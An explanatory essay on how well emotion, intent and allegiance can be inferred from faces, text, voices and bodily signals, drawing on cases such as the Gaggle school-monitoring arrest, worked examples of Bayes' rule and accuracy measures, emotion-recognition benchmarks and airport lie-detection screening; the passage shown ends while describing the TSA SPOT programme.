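# The scientific validity of inferring intent and allegiance from behavioural and emotional data

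## What it takes to infer a state of mind from data

Inferring mental states from data means judging what people feel, intend or support from things that others can record about them, such as their faces and voices, what they write, what they click on and where police have stopped them before. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces, trace the belief that faces reveal the mind back to Aristotle and Cicero. Software now makes such judgements continuously about large populations, and schools, police forces, employers and advertisers act on them. The results range from the choice of an advertisement to the loss of a person's liberty. Whether these actions have a sound basis depends on validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture in the setting where people use it.

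### One message, four possible claims

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, though she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote: "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The message set off an alert in Gaggle, a commercial program her school used to monitor what pupils wrote on school accounts, and police arrested her that morning. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press that, according to the girl's family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

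The alert was correct if it was only a claim about what the girl did, because she did type the sentence. But one sentence in a chat log doesn't establish what she felt, intended or supported. A claim about what she felt, such as hatred of Mexicans, would need evidence about her emotions at that moment, and a claim about what she intended would need evidence of a plan. A claim that she supported a movement that wants such killings would concern her allegiance, meaning a person's support for or loyalty to a party, state, movement or armed group.

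People can usually check a claim about a visible object quickly by looking at the footage, but they can't check a claim about intention this way because footage doesn't show intentions. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps. School officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, though the police still came, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*.

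The legal dispute over the Tennessee arrest depended on the same distinction. The girl's school board argued that state law obliged officials to suspend her and call the police whether or not the threat was serious, ProPublica reported. On that reading, her intent did not matter. Judge Aleta Trauger wrote that this "leads to absurdity", because the analysis should consider how implausible it was that a middle-school pupil would kill all Mexicans. She let the family's lawsuit go forward in November 2024.

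### From signal to sanction

Most systems of this kind share the chain of steps that led from the girl's chat messages to her cell. The chain begins with a *signal*, which is a raw recording such as a video, a voice or, in her case, the text of a chat. A program computes *features* from the signal. These may be as simple as the presence of the word "kill" or as opaque as a long list of numbers that a machine-learning model has learned to extract. The features are supposed to bear on a *construct*, which is what the system is meant to measure, such as anger, hostile intent or loyalty. Since nobody can observe the construct directly, designers use an observable quantity, called a *proxy*, in its place. One possible proxy for an intent to do harm is a message's resemblance to others that reviewers have labelled as threats.

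The program then turns the features into a *score*, and someone has to choose a *threshold*. A score above the threshold produces a *flag*, an output that singles out a person, text or place for attention. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous messages but also more of the harmless ones, so the choice depends partly on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous message or to flag a harmless one, which can't be determined from data alone. Finally, people decide how to respond to the flag, possibly with a *sanction*.

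According to Fortune (2025), Gaggle's algorithm picks out possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's human reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter might be serious. The company sorts flagged content into three tiers, and the highest, "possible student situations", triggers immediate contact with school officials. *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal commentary on the product, reports that critics doubt this safeguard because the company employs low-paid contract reviewers and expects them to process hundreds of incidents an hour, which leaves less than twenty seconds for each.

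In the Tennessee case, the software recorded the message accurately, and the message did contain violent words. The error came in the step from feature to construct, from violent words to violent intent, and nobody corrected it at a later step. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". He has a point, since a flag too weak to justify an arrest may still justify a conversation. But a vendor does not control what its customers do with a flag. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation.

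### Reasoning backwards from a sign

The step from feature to construct is called *reverse inference*, which means reasoning from an observed sign back to the mental state that supposedly caused it. Barrett and colleagues write it as a conditional probability, p(state | sign), the probability of the state given the sign. Someone who concludes from a scowl that a person is angry has assumed that p(anger | scowl) is high.

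Many studies measure the opposite quantity, p(sign | state): they make people angry and count how many scowl. The two are easy to confuse and can differ enormously. Perhaps nearly everyone who plans to attack a school writes about killing at some point. It does not follow that nearly everyone who writes about killing plans to attack a school, because so many other people write about it too, in jokes, song lyrics and history essays. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

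p(state | sign) = p(sign | state) × p(state) / p(sign)

Suppose that 100 people sit in a waiting room and 10 of them are angry. A camera flags everyone who scowls. Eight of the angry people scowl, and so do nine of the others, who are concentrating or have a headache.

| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowling (flagged) | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not scowling (not flagged) | 2 | 81 | 83 |
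| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Here p(scowl | anger) is 8 out of 10, or 80%, but p(anger | scowl) is 8 out of 17, or 47%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.17 = 0.47. A camera that flags scowling people as angry would therefore detect 80% of the angry people but be wrong about more than half of the people it flags.

The standard measures of accuracy all come out of this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
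|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the screened population that really has the trait | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of true cases that the test flags | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the trait whom the test flags | 9 of 90 = 10% |
| Precision (or positive predictive value) | Share of flagged people who really have the trait | 8 of 17 = 47% |
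| Overall accuracy | Share of all people whom the test classifies correctly | 89 of 100 = 89% |

Overall accuracy is the figure most likely to mislead. A camera that flagged nobody would be right about the 90 people who are not angry and would score 90%, one point better than the working camera. For someone the camera has flagged, the figure that matters is precision. Precision depends on the base rate and falls steeply when the target is rarer than angry people in a waiting room, as a later section shows.

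Two more measures apply when a system gives graded scores. *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The waiting room contains 900 possible pairs of one angry and one non-angry person. If the only scores are "scowling" and "not scowling", the angry person scores higher in 648 pairs, the non-angry person scores higher in 18, and 234 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 765 out of 900, an AUC of 0.85. That would look respectable in a journal, even though more than half of the camera's flags are wrong. AUC measures how well a system ranks people and does not depend on the base rate, so it cannot show how many of the flagged people are false alarms.

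*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the camera's display gave each scowling person an 80% probability of being angry, it would be badly calibrated, since only 47% of them are. Even a perfectly calibrated display can be uninformative. If 10% of the people in the room are angry, a display that gave everyone a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify who is angry.

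Real figures for precision are scarce. Lurye notes that monitoring companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a school district keeps its own count, as Lawrence, Kansas, did. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. By their judgement, precision was a little above one-third. Sensitivity remains unknown because the alerts do not include pupils in trouble whom the software missed.

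### Four conditions for a justified inference

Barrett and colleagues draw on the general theory of psychological measurement to set four criteria for a justified reverse inference. They wrote the criteria for faces, but the same criteria apply to any sign of any mental state.

The sign must have *reliability*, meaning it must appear consistently when the state is present. If a scowl expresses anger, angry people should scowl most of the time. Under the convention used in the review, rates of 70 to 90% count as strong evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. Reliability in this sense is also called sensitivity, and it proves little alone, because someone who scowls all day will also scowl whenever they are angry.

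The inference therefore requires *specificity*, meaning that the sign is rare when the state is absent. A scowl is not specific to anger if people also scowl when they are confused, have indigestion or are trying to influence somebody. In the waiting room example, specificity is 81 out of 90, which is one minus the false positive rate.

*Generalisability* means that the pattern holds across studies, populations and settings. A link between scowls and anger among American students in a laboratory might not hold in a small, remote society or among people blind from birth. Similarly, evidence that a threat detector works on adults' public posts does not establish that it works on the private jokes of 13-year-olds.

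The hardest condition to meet is *validity*. Even if a sign is reliable, specific and general in every experiment, it justifies the inference only if the people in those experiments were in the state in question. Showing this takes evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression of the face, preferably objective measures. Barrett and colleagues observe that studies of expression almost never address this, and they conclude that facial movements fall short even on the first three criteria. Where a sign fails any of the four, they recommend a plain description, such as "the person scowled". In the Tennessee case, the equivalent would have been that a pupil wrote a sentence containing the word "kill". Everyone could have accepted that description, but it would have settled very little.

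### The ground-truth problem

Every accuracy figure in the waiting-room example depended on somebody knowing who was angry. In real research, this knowledge has to come from a *ground truth*, the record of correct answers that researchers use to score an inference. A biopsy can provide it for a tumour, but no comparable test exists for intent or allegiance. Developers therefore train and test their systems on substitutes, mainly people's reports about themselves, other people's labels, and official records such as arrests and convictions.

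Self-reports are the most direct evidence of a state of mind, but they depend on candour, and a person who is planning an attack has a strong reason to lie. Even candid answers can be limited evidence. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) discusses a well-known study that paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their social media photographs. The study treated the questionnaire results as ground truth, whereas clinicians use such questionnaires as one aid alongside interviews, examinations and medical history.

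Observers' labels are cheaper to collect in bulk. Companies pay annotators to assign a category to each image or text, and usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which leaves one "correct" label per item and no record of the disagreement. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) tested how well observers' labels match writers' own, using posts that the writers had labelled with the emotions they meant to express, chosen from 27 emotions and "neutral". Human annotators and large language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45. The language models did better than the humans on most emotions, but neither did well. A model that reproduced its annotators' labels perfectly would therefore score 100% accuracy but could still be wrong about the writers much of the time.

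Arrests and convictions record decisions by police or courts, and their official status can make them look like firmer evidence than they are. ProPublica and its partner WPLN News found that police in Hamilton County, Tennessee, were arresting children over alleged threats even though school officials had classed most of the incidents as "low level" with "no evidence of motive". One 13-year-old with intellectual disabilities told his teacher that the school would blow up if she looked in his backpack. She looked and found a stuffed animal. Police still arrested him, and the juvenile court later dismissed the case. A developer who used arrests as ground truth would count him as a true case of threatening violence, while one who used court findings would count him as a false alarm. The same software output would be right in one evaluation and wrong in the other. So "90% accurate" may mean only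 that a system agrees with its labels nine times in ten, and the labels need separate justification.

### Whether a correlation finds the construct

Engelmann and Nissenbaum generalise from such cases, arguing that the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything" is mostly unjustified. This belief has led some privacy scholars to give up on special legal protection for sensitive data, since protecting data about a person's politics seems pointless if shopping habits reveal the same thing. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call the underlying fault *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complex construct to fit data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it, because those data are easy to get.

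Engelmann and Nissenbaum's clearest example is political orientation. Researchers collect whatever data are available about social media users who have declared a party, such as their likes and number of friends. They train a model to learn which patterns go with which declaration, then apply it to users who have declared nothing. Strictly speaking, the model detects a resemblance to people who chose to announce their politics. To call this a discovery of political orientation, the researchers would need a prior account of what political orientation is and why these data should bear on it, and the method is attractive because it lets them skip that work. Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed since 1971, in a field with a mature theory of what they were measuring.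 They also describe "proxy hopping", in which developers infer one construct from another that is itself an inference. A screening system would be proxy hopping if it inferred anger from a face and then hostile intent from the anger.

Defenders of prediction reply that a useful forecast needs no theory. Many American insurers set premiums partly by credit score, on the grounds that people who handle money badly file more claims. The insurer needs this correlation to persist, but doesn't have to know why it exists or hold any view about the customer's character. Similarly, a scowl in the waiting room raises the probability of anger from 10% to 47%, so a receptionist with time to speak to only a few people would do well to start with the people who are scowling, whichever theory of emotion is correct.

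This reply is partly right, and it justifies more than Engelmann and Nissenbaum's argument might suggest. If photo colours did predict questionnaire scores in fresh samples, they might be worth using to decide whom to offer a proper assessment. But the reply works only where the forecast can eventually be checked against an observable event. An insurer whose correlation has weakened will see it in the claims filed and in its accounts. No such event settles whether a 13-year-old meant what she typed, or whether a man who has never declared his politics is loyal to the state. A forecaster can instead predict something observable, such as whether a person will commit an act of violence within a year, and be tested on that. But that forecast is about an act, and how often members of a group later commit such acts is no evidence that any one member has already formed the intent.

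## Reading emotion from faces, voices and bodily signals

Software that labels people as angry or happy usually locates the face in each frame of a video, scores the movements of individual facial muscles, and then maps the pattern of movements to an emotion. The scores follow the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system assigns a number to each visible movement, or *action unit*, such as 4 for lowering the brow, 9 for wrinkling the nose and 12 for pulling up the corners of the lips.

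AFFDEX, a commercial program that many researchers use, scores 19 facial movements, called action units, in every frame from 0 (likely absent) to 100 (likely present). It converts these into scores for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026), a study by University College London researchers, calculated how much each movement counted towards each emotion score. The lip-corner movement carried 74% of the total weight for happiness, so a high happiness score mainly indicates that the person smiled. Nose-wrinkling carried 62% of the weight for disgust.

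The muscle scores are fairly easy to check, because a trained coder can replay the footage and see whether the brow came down. Software does make mistakes at this step. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, coded their photographs by hand because their certified coders had found that software consistently got certain action units wrong. Coders can spot such mistakes and engineers can fix them, but nobody can confirm from the footage that a lowered brow meant anger. Inferring anger from the brow is a reverse inference, and whether it works depends on how emotions and faces are related.

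### Two theories of expression

Much of this software is based on *basic emotion theory*, which Ekman and his colleagues developed. It holds that certain emotions evolved their own characteristic expressions, which people everywhere make and recognise. The prototype for anger, for instance, combines furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. The theory allows for people adding or omitting a movement, or suppressing the whole expression where their culture disapproves of it. But the link between emotion and expression has to be tight enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face with confidence.

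Some of the early evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Ekman's team read them short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were in the story. The team then showed recordings of nine Fore participants to 34 American students, who chose among six emotions. Barrett and colleagues report that the students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but did no better than chance for surprise (27%) and fear (18%). The agreement on the first four is striking between groups with so little in common, but the Fore were making faces on request. Barrett and colleagues looked for studies that measured facial movements during real emotions in small, remote societies and found none.

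The rival view is that people fit their expressions to the situation, including who else is present and what they want from those people. An angry person might then scowl, widen their eyes or even laugh, and a scowl might have nothing to do with anger. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, imagine asking a friend about the weather and getting a scowl. Perhaps the weather is awful, the question was silly, or the friend is still upset about yesterday's argument. An observer who doesn't know about the argument can't tell which explanation is right by studying the face more closely.

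Both camps accept that people smile when happy more often than they would by chance. They disagree about how much more often, which can be measured. Le Mau and colleagues used a convention that Barrett and colleagues had adapted from basic emotion researchers. Under this convention, basic emotion theory has strong support if the predicted expression appears in more than 70% of instances of an emotion and rarely in instances of other emotions.

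They applied this standard to 604 photographs of professional actors, who had posed in response to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a Porsche reverse into his Harley. Volunteers rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, and three experts coded the actors' faces. To compare an actor's face with the predicted one, the team doubled the number of action units the two faces shared and divided by their combined total. For example, if the predicted face for happiness has raised cheeks and raised lip corners (action units 6 and 12), and the actor raises the lip corners, parts the lips and drops the jaw (12, 25 and 26), the faces share one action unit and the match is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

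Only fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate reliability and specificity. Photographs of actors are weak evidence of how ordinary people look when they feel something, and Barrett co-authored both this study and the 2019 review. The result still counts against the basic theory, because actors want an audience to understand them and would have good reason to use standard expressions if these existed for all 13 emotions.

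### How often the expected face appears

The review by Barrett and colleagues drew on more than 1,000 studies. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that try to evoke an emotion, often with a film clip, and record people's facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled these experiments in a meta-analysis. In an early version with 47 studies and 3,599 participants, the average correlation between the predicted expression and the measured emotion was 0.32, and the expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes. When they expanded the analysis to 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the correlation was 0.31 and the expression appeared in 22% of episodes.

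People made the expected facial expression in fewer than one in four episodes. A correlation of 0.31 means that differences in expression account for only about 10% (0.31 squared) of the variation in measured emotion. By the review's convention, both figures are weak evidence of reliability.

Two field studies looked for the *Duchenne smile* in people who had just won a judo match. This smile lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many people regard it as the mark of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. Weak emotion is a less plausible explanation here than in laboratory studies, where a defender of the basic theory could argue that film clips produce only weak emotions and therefore weak expressions.

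Faces could still be useful evidence despite the 22% figure, because a sign that appears rarely can be informative if it almost never appears without the emotion. Researchers need the false positive rate to check this, but most of the published studies don't report it, so Barrett and colleagues found no overall estimate of specificity to cite.

If people are angry in 200 of 1,000 moments and scowl in 22% of those 200, that makes 44 angry scowls. How much a scowl reveals about anger then depends entirely on how often they scowl in the other 800 moments, and that number is missing.

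| How often people scowl when not angry | Scowls without anger | Share of all scowls that come with anger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 8 | 44 of 52 = 85% |
| 5% of the time | 40 | 44 of 84 = 52% |
| 22% of the time | 176 | 44 of 220 = 20% |

If people scowl in only 1% of the moments when they are not angry, a scowl is strong evidence of anger. If they scowl in 22% of those moments, a scowl is no evidence of anger, because the chance that a scowling person is angry is still 20%, the same as across all moments. Research on how often angry people scowl cannot show which rate is closer to real life. The scattered evidence on how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion is not encouraging. For example, people can produce a Duchenne smile at will when they are not happy, and they often do so to signal friendliness or submission.

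### Heart rate, sweat and other bodily signals

Sensors can precisely measure heart rate, breathing and skin conductance (which rises with sweating), and all of these change during emotions. But Barrett and colleagues conclude that such measures do not reliably and specifically distinguish one emotion from another. For example, a person's heart can race from anger, fear, delight or physical exertion.

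Because there is no distinct bodily signature for each emotion, researchers studying faces cannot use one to establish that someone is angry before looking at the person's face. Most experiments instead compare the face with what participants say they feel, what observers think they feel, or what the experimenter expected a film clip to make them feel. Barrett and colleagues point out that many papers describe agreement between people's judgements as accuracy.

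The newest research has the same problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, that physiological measurements "do not constitute emotional ground truth". The best-known collections of such data are also small, because volunteers have to wear laboratory equipment. DEAP comes from 32 people watching music videos, and DREAMER from 23 people watching film clips. Both asked participants to rate how pleasant and how activated they felt (*valence* and *arousal*), and how much in control. These ratings are a more modest target than naming an emotion, and may be a more realistic one, but they are less useful for detecting anger, since a highly activated person in an unpleasant state might be furious or terrified.

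### Average faces and individual faces

The best evidence for reading emotions from faces is an experiment by Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), reported in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. The experiment used 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, pets and practical jokes. The team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching these videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants selected the emotions each video made them feel from a list of 34 and rated their strength from 1 to 100. Human raters and a neural network then described the face in every recording, producing 102 numbers per recording. The team used these numbers to predict what people had reported feeling, always testing the model on a video that had not been used to fit it.

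This worked very well for averages. The average facial expression of a video's viewers predicted their average feelings with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The team corrected both figures for sampling error, so they estimate what a large sample would give. With data from all countries combined, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise. Facial expressions distinguished at least 12 kinds of feeling, twice as many as the six that most research has focused on. However, they did not separate anger from sadness, which shared a single dimension, and this is a problem for anyone trying to identify angry people.

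These results show that faces carry some information about feelings. Barrett and colleagues do not dispute this, and they say explicitly that facial movements are not meaningless. Cowen and colleagues measured how much information there is, and found much more from a group than from one person. When they used a single recording to predict the average feelings that a video evoked, the correlation was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

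The difference comes from averaging. One viewer laughs at a practical joke, another winces and a third sits still. A single American recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression, and the other 85.5% was peculiar to that viewer and that moment. Averaging makes the peculiarities cancel out. With N recordings, the share captured is

N × 0.145 / (N × 0.145 + 0.855)

which comes to 63% for ten viewers and 89% for fifty. A film studio can exploit this by showing a comedy to fifty people. A police officer with one suspect cannot.

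The figure of 0.26 may understate how much a face reveals about a person's feelings, because it measures how well one person's face predicts the feelings of the average viewer. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's faces with their own reports, about 70% of what expressions explained was specific to the individual. People's faces therefore reflect their own feelings to some degree, but the team could not say how accurately, because nobody knows how consistently people would report their feelings on a form with 34 options. They concluded that their data do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of a person's emotional state. This conclusion carries some weight because several of them work at Google or at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

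The task was probably easier in this experiment than it would be for a hidden camera, because participants knew they were being recorded and were told, "Use your face expressively". The team added that instruction after people in pilot studies said they had held back.

The comparison between countries supports Ekman's side of the argument but counts against the software. When the team fitted a model to American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, the correlation was only 0.01. The main reason was that Japanese participants moved their faces less. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe. After the team rescaled each country's expressions to the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. This suggests that the expressions had much the same meaning in both countries but differed in strength. A camera in a railway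 station could make this correction only if it had a baseline for each passer-by or for each one's culture.

### Testing a commercial product

*A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions*, from University College London, tested AFFDEX on 250 video clips from five public databases. Most of the people in the clips were reacting to films, and none were acting. Each of five emotions had 50 clips, half showing men and half showing women. The researchers had wanted to include anger, the emotion of most interest to security services, but the databases held too few examples. For each clip, they averaged AFFDEX's scores for each emotion over all the frames and took the emotion with the highest average as its answer.

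AFFDEX classified 34.4% of the clips correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five emotions. Accuracy varied widely around that average. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Emotion | Clips of this emotion that AFFDEX flagged (of 50) | Other clips that it flagged (of 200) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 47 (94%) | 85 | 35.6% |
| Surprise | 12 (24%) | 21 | 36.4% |
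| Disgust | 12 (24%) | 29 | 29.3% |
| Fear | 8 (16%) | 14 | 36.4% |
| Sadness | 7 (14%) | 3 | 70.0% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this product detects 94% of happy people, but only 47 of its 132 "happiness" labels (35.6%) were correct. The other 85 were applied to clips of people who were supposed to be feeling something else, including more than half of the fear clips and more than half of the disgust clips. This happened because the product gives heavy weight to the lip corners, and people who are watching something frightening or disgusting evidently often smile.

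Some of the 85 may be mistakes in the labels. A person who laughed at a clip from a horror film may have been amused, in which case AFFDEX was right but was marked wrong. The test is also small, with ten clips per emotion from each database, and it covers one version of one product. But AFFDEX's developers trained it on a large collection of spontaneous faces, so training only on posed faces does not explain its failures. The result is not unusual either. The researchers note that earlier studies of spontaneous expressions often reported recognition rates between 15% and 65%.

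AFFDEX also did better on men than on women, correctly classifying 40.0% of the male faces (50 of 125) and 28.8% of the female ones (36 of 125), a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. The gap was widest for disgust, which it recognised in 10 of 25 men but only 2 of 25 women. The study does not establish the cause. The researchers could not make the same comparison for age or ethnic background, because the databases recorded these inconsistently or not at all.

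### Multimodal models and the labels they learn from

Many newer systems skip the muscle scores. *Multimodal language models* accept images, sound and video as well as text, so a user can show one a photograph and ask what the person is feeling. In principle this is an advance, because such a model can use the surroundings and the conversation, which the critics of basic emotion theory say give an expression its meaning.

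*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal large language models on 11,072 photographs of faces, mostly without such context. The models had to choose from a list of seven or eight emotions. The best of them, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, matched the official label for 61.55% of the photographs, compared with 12.5 to 14.3% for guessing. Its scores for individual emotions ranged from 82 out of 100 for happiness to 9 for contempt, with fear at 43. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched only 23% of the labels, largely because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

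Those models date from 2025, and their scores can be improved on quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on about 360,000 labelled images, and it outperformed the leading general-purpose models. But a higher score means closer agreement with the labels, so the value of the score depends on where the labels came from.

In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three specialised face-reading networks separately on each of three large photograph collections, then tested every trained version on all three. The best network scored 92% on RAF-DB after training on other images from that collection, but the same trained version scored only 49% on AffectNet. Each network scored highest on each collection when it had trained on images from it. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion differs between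 collections, partly because each group of annotators followed its own conventions. The 92% score therefore partly reflects the conventions of the people who labelled RAF-DB.

The survey by Wu and colleagues lists who labelled the main collections. The last column of this table adds what the labels record, inferred from who assigned them.

| Collection | Contents | Source of the labels | What the labels record |
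|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 318,969 face photographs from image searches | One or two annotators per image | Perceived emotion |
| RAF-DB | 15,339 face photographs from the web | About 40 annotators per image | Perceived emotion |
| MSP-Podcast | 151,654 clips of speech from podcasts | At least five annotators per clip | Perceived emotion |
| ESD | 35,000 clips of acted speech | The emotion that the speaker acted | Performed emotion |
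| DEAP | 1,280 recordings of bodily signals | The participants themselves | Felt emotion, as reported |
| SEED | 675 recordings of brain activity | The choice of film clip | Emotion that the film was meant to evoke |

Nearly all the labels for faces and voices record what an observer perceived or what an actor performed. Jamróz and colleagues say that nobody can be certain whether the people in such photographs felt the labelled emotion, because the annotators labelled the photographs afterwards. Labels for felt emotion appear mainly in the small collections of bodily signals.

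Voice software has the same weakness. It works from pitch, loudness and rhythm, or from patterns learned by a neural network, and several of its standard collections consist of actors' speech. A program that does well on these recordings can recognise what an actor was trying to convey. But actors want listeners to hear the emotion, whereas a frightened or furious caller may be trying to hide it. Podcast speech is closer to ordinary life, but its labels still come from listeners. Some researchers have begun to account for disagreement between listeners. VoxEmo, a 2026 benchmark covering 35 collections of speech, allows models to give probabilities for several emotions instead of a single label.

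Most collections of emotion-labelled data keep only the items on which annotators agreed. Wu and colleagues cite a set of emotional images from Flickr and Instagram, whose makers discarded about three-quarters of the candidates because too few annotators agreed on the emotion. A test built this way leaves out the ambiguous cases that a system using cameras in a public place would have to handle.

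In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that language models attribute emotions differently to men and women. They swapped the gender of the person in each of 1,000 written descriptions of photographs and asked six models which of 26 emotions the person felt. They then tested, for each emotion, whether a model chose it more often for one gender. Only 4 of the 155 tests they could run were significant, none of them for GPT-5 mini. Chance alone would produce about eight if the tests were independent. This is mildly reassuring about gender stereotypes in the models' handling of text. But the models saw no faces, and the study did not check whether their answers were correct, so it does not show whether a multimodal model would repeat AFFDEX's gap between male and female faces.

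### From emotion to intention

Even a program that measured anger perfectly would not measure intent. Most people who are furious in a queue intend at most to complain, while someone who decided on an attack months ago may feel calm on the day. Inferring anger from a signal such as a facial expression, and then hostile intent from the anger, is proxy hopping, and the second inference adds its own errors. If half of the people a camera flags as angry really are angry, and one angry person in a hundred intends to hurt someone, then only about one flagged person in 200 is angry and intends to hurt someone.

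Research on emotion recognition offers little help with this step. Some of it is called intent recognition, but "intent" has a narrower meaning there. MIntRec, one of the standard datasets, consists of 2,224 clips from the American sitcom *Superstore*. Its annotators recorded what a character was trying to communicate with a line of dialogue, not what the character planned to do.

The same face can even suggest opposite intentions to people from different cultures. In basic emotion theory, wide eyes and a gasping mouth express fear, and a frightened person is more likely to need help than to do harm. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand read that face as anger and a threat to attack. An American airport officer whose training drew on Ekman's prototypes would therefore see a possible victim in a face that Trobriand Islanders find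 threatening.

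## Detecting lies and hostile intent

An officer who looks for fear in a traveller's face usually wants to know something else, such as whether the traveller is lying or plans to hurt somebody. Most attempts to detect lies and hostile plans assume that liars are under stress, because they have to keep a false story straight and worry about getting caught, and that this stress shows in their faces, voices, movements and pulse. People who are about to commit an attack supposedly show stress in the same way, so a trained observer or a sensor should be able to pick them out.

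*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes this as a chain of assumptions that runs from small facial movements to emotional states, then to lying, and finally to guilt. The central flaw is that scrutiny makes innocent people anxious too. A truthful traveller whom an officer pulls out of a queue may be afraid of missing her flight or of not being believed, and she will try to look honest, just as a liar would. The step from lying to guilt is also unreliable, because someone may lie at a border about cigarettes or an affair, while an attacker whom nobody questions has no need to lie.

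### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. At those rates, judges who heard 100 liars and 100 honest people would disbelieve 47 of the liars and 39 of the honest people, so only 55% of their accusations would be correct. People have some ability to detect lies, but it is far too weak to settle whether a particular person is lying.

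The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, arrived at the same figure. For its report *Aviation Security* (2013), GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, and found that observers were no better than chance, or only slightly better (54%), at detecting lies. Training did not seem to help, as one of the four found no difference in accuracy between untrained people and people trained in fields such as law enforcement.

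People may fail to detect lies because they have a false stereotype of how liars behave and so look for the wrong signs, an explanation that Hartwig and Bond (2011) discuss in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*. For example, many people expect liars to move their hands, feet and legs more, but a 2007 meta-analysis that GAO reviewed found that people move less when they lie. Even a correct list of signs might not help much. Fidgeting, shifts in posture and lack of eye contact are among the most studied signs, and all of them correlate only weakly with lying.

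### Screening passengers at American airports

While this evidence was accumulating, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, built a programme to screen passengers by their behaviour, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). TSA began testing SPOT in 2003 and deployed it nationwide from 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) pointed out that TSA had done so without first establishing that the programme had a scientific basis. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

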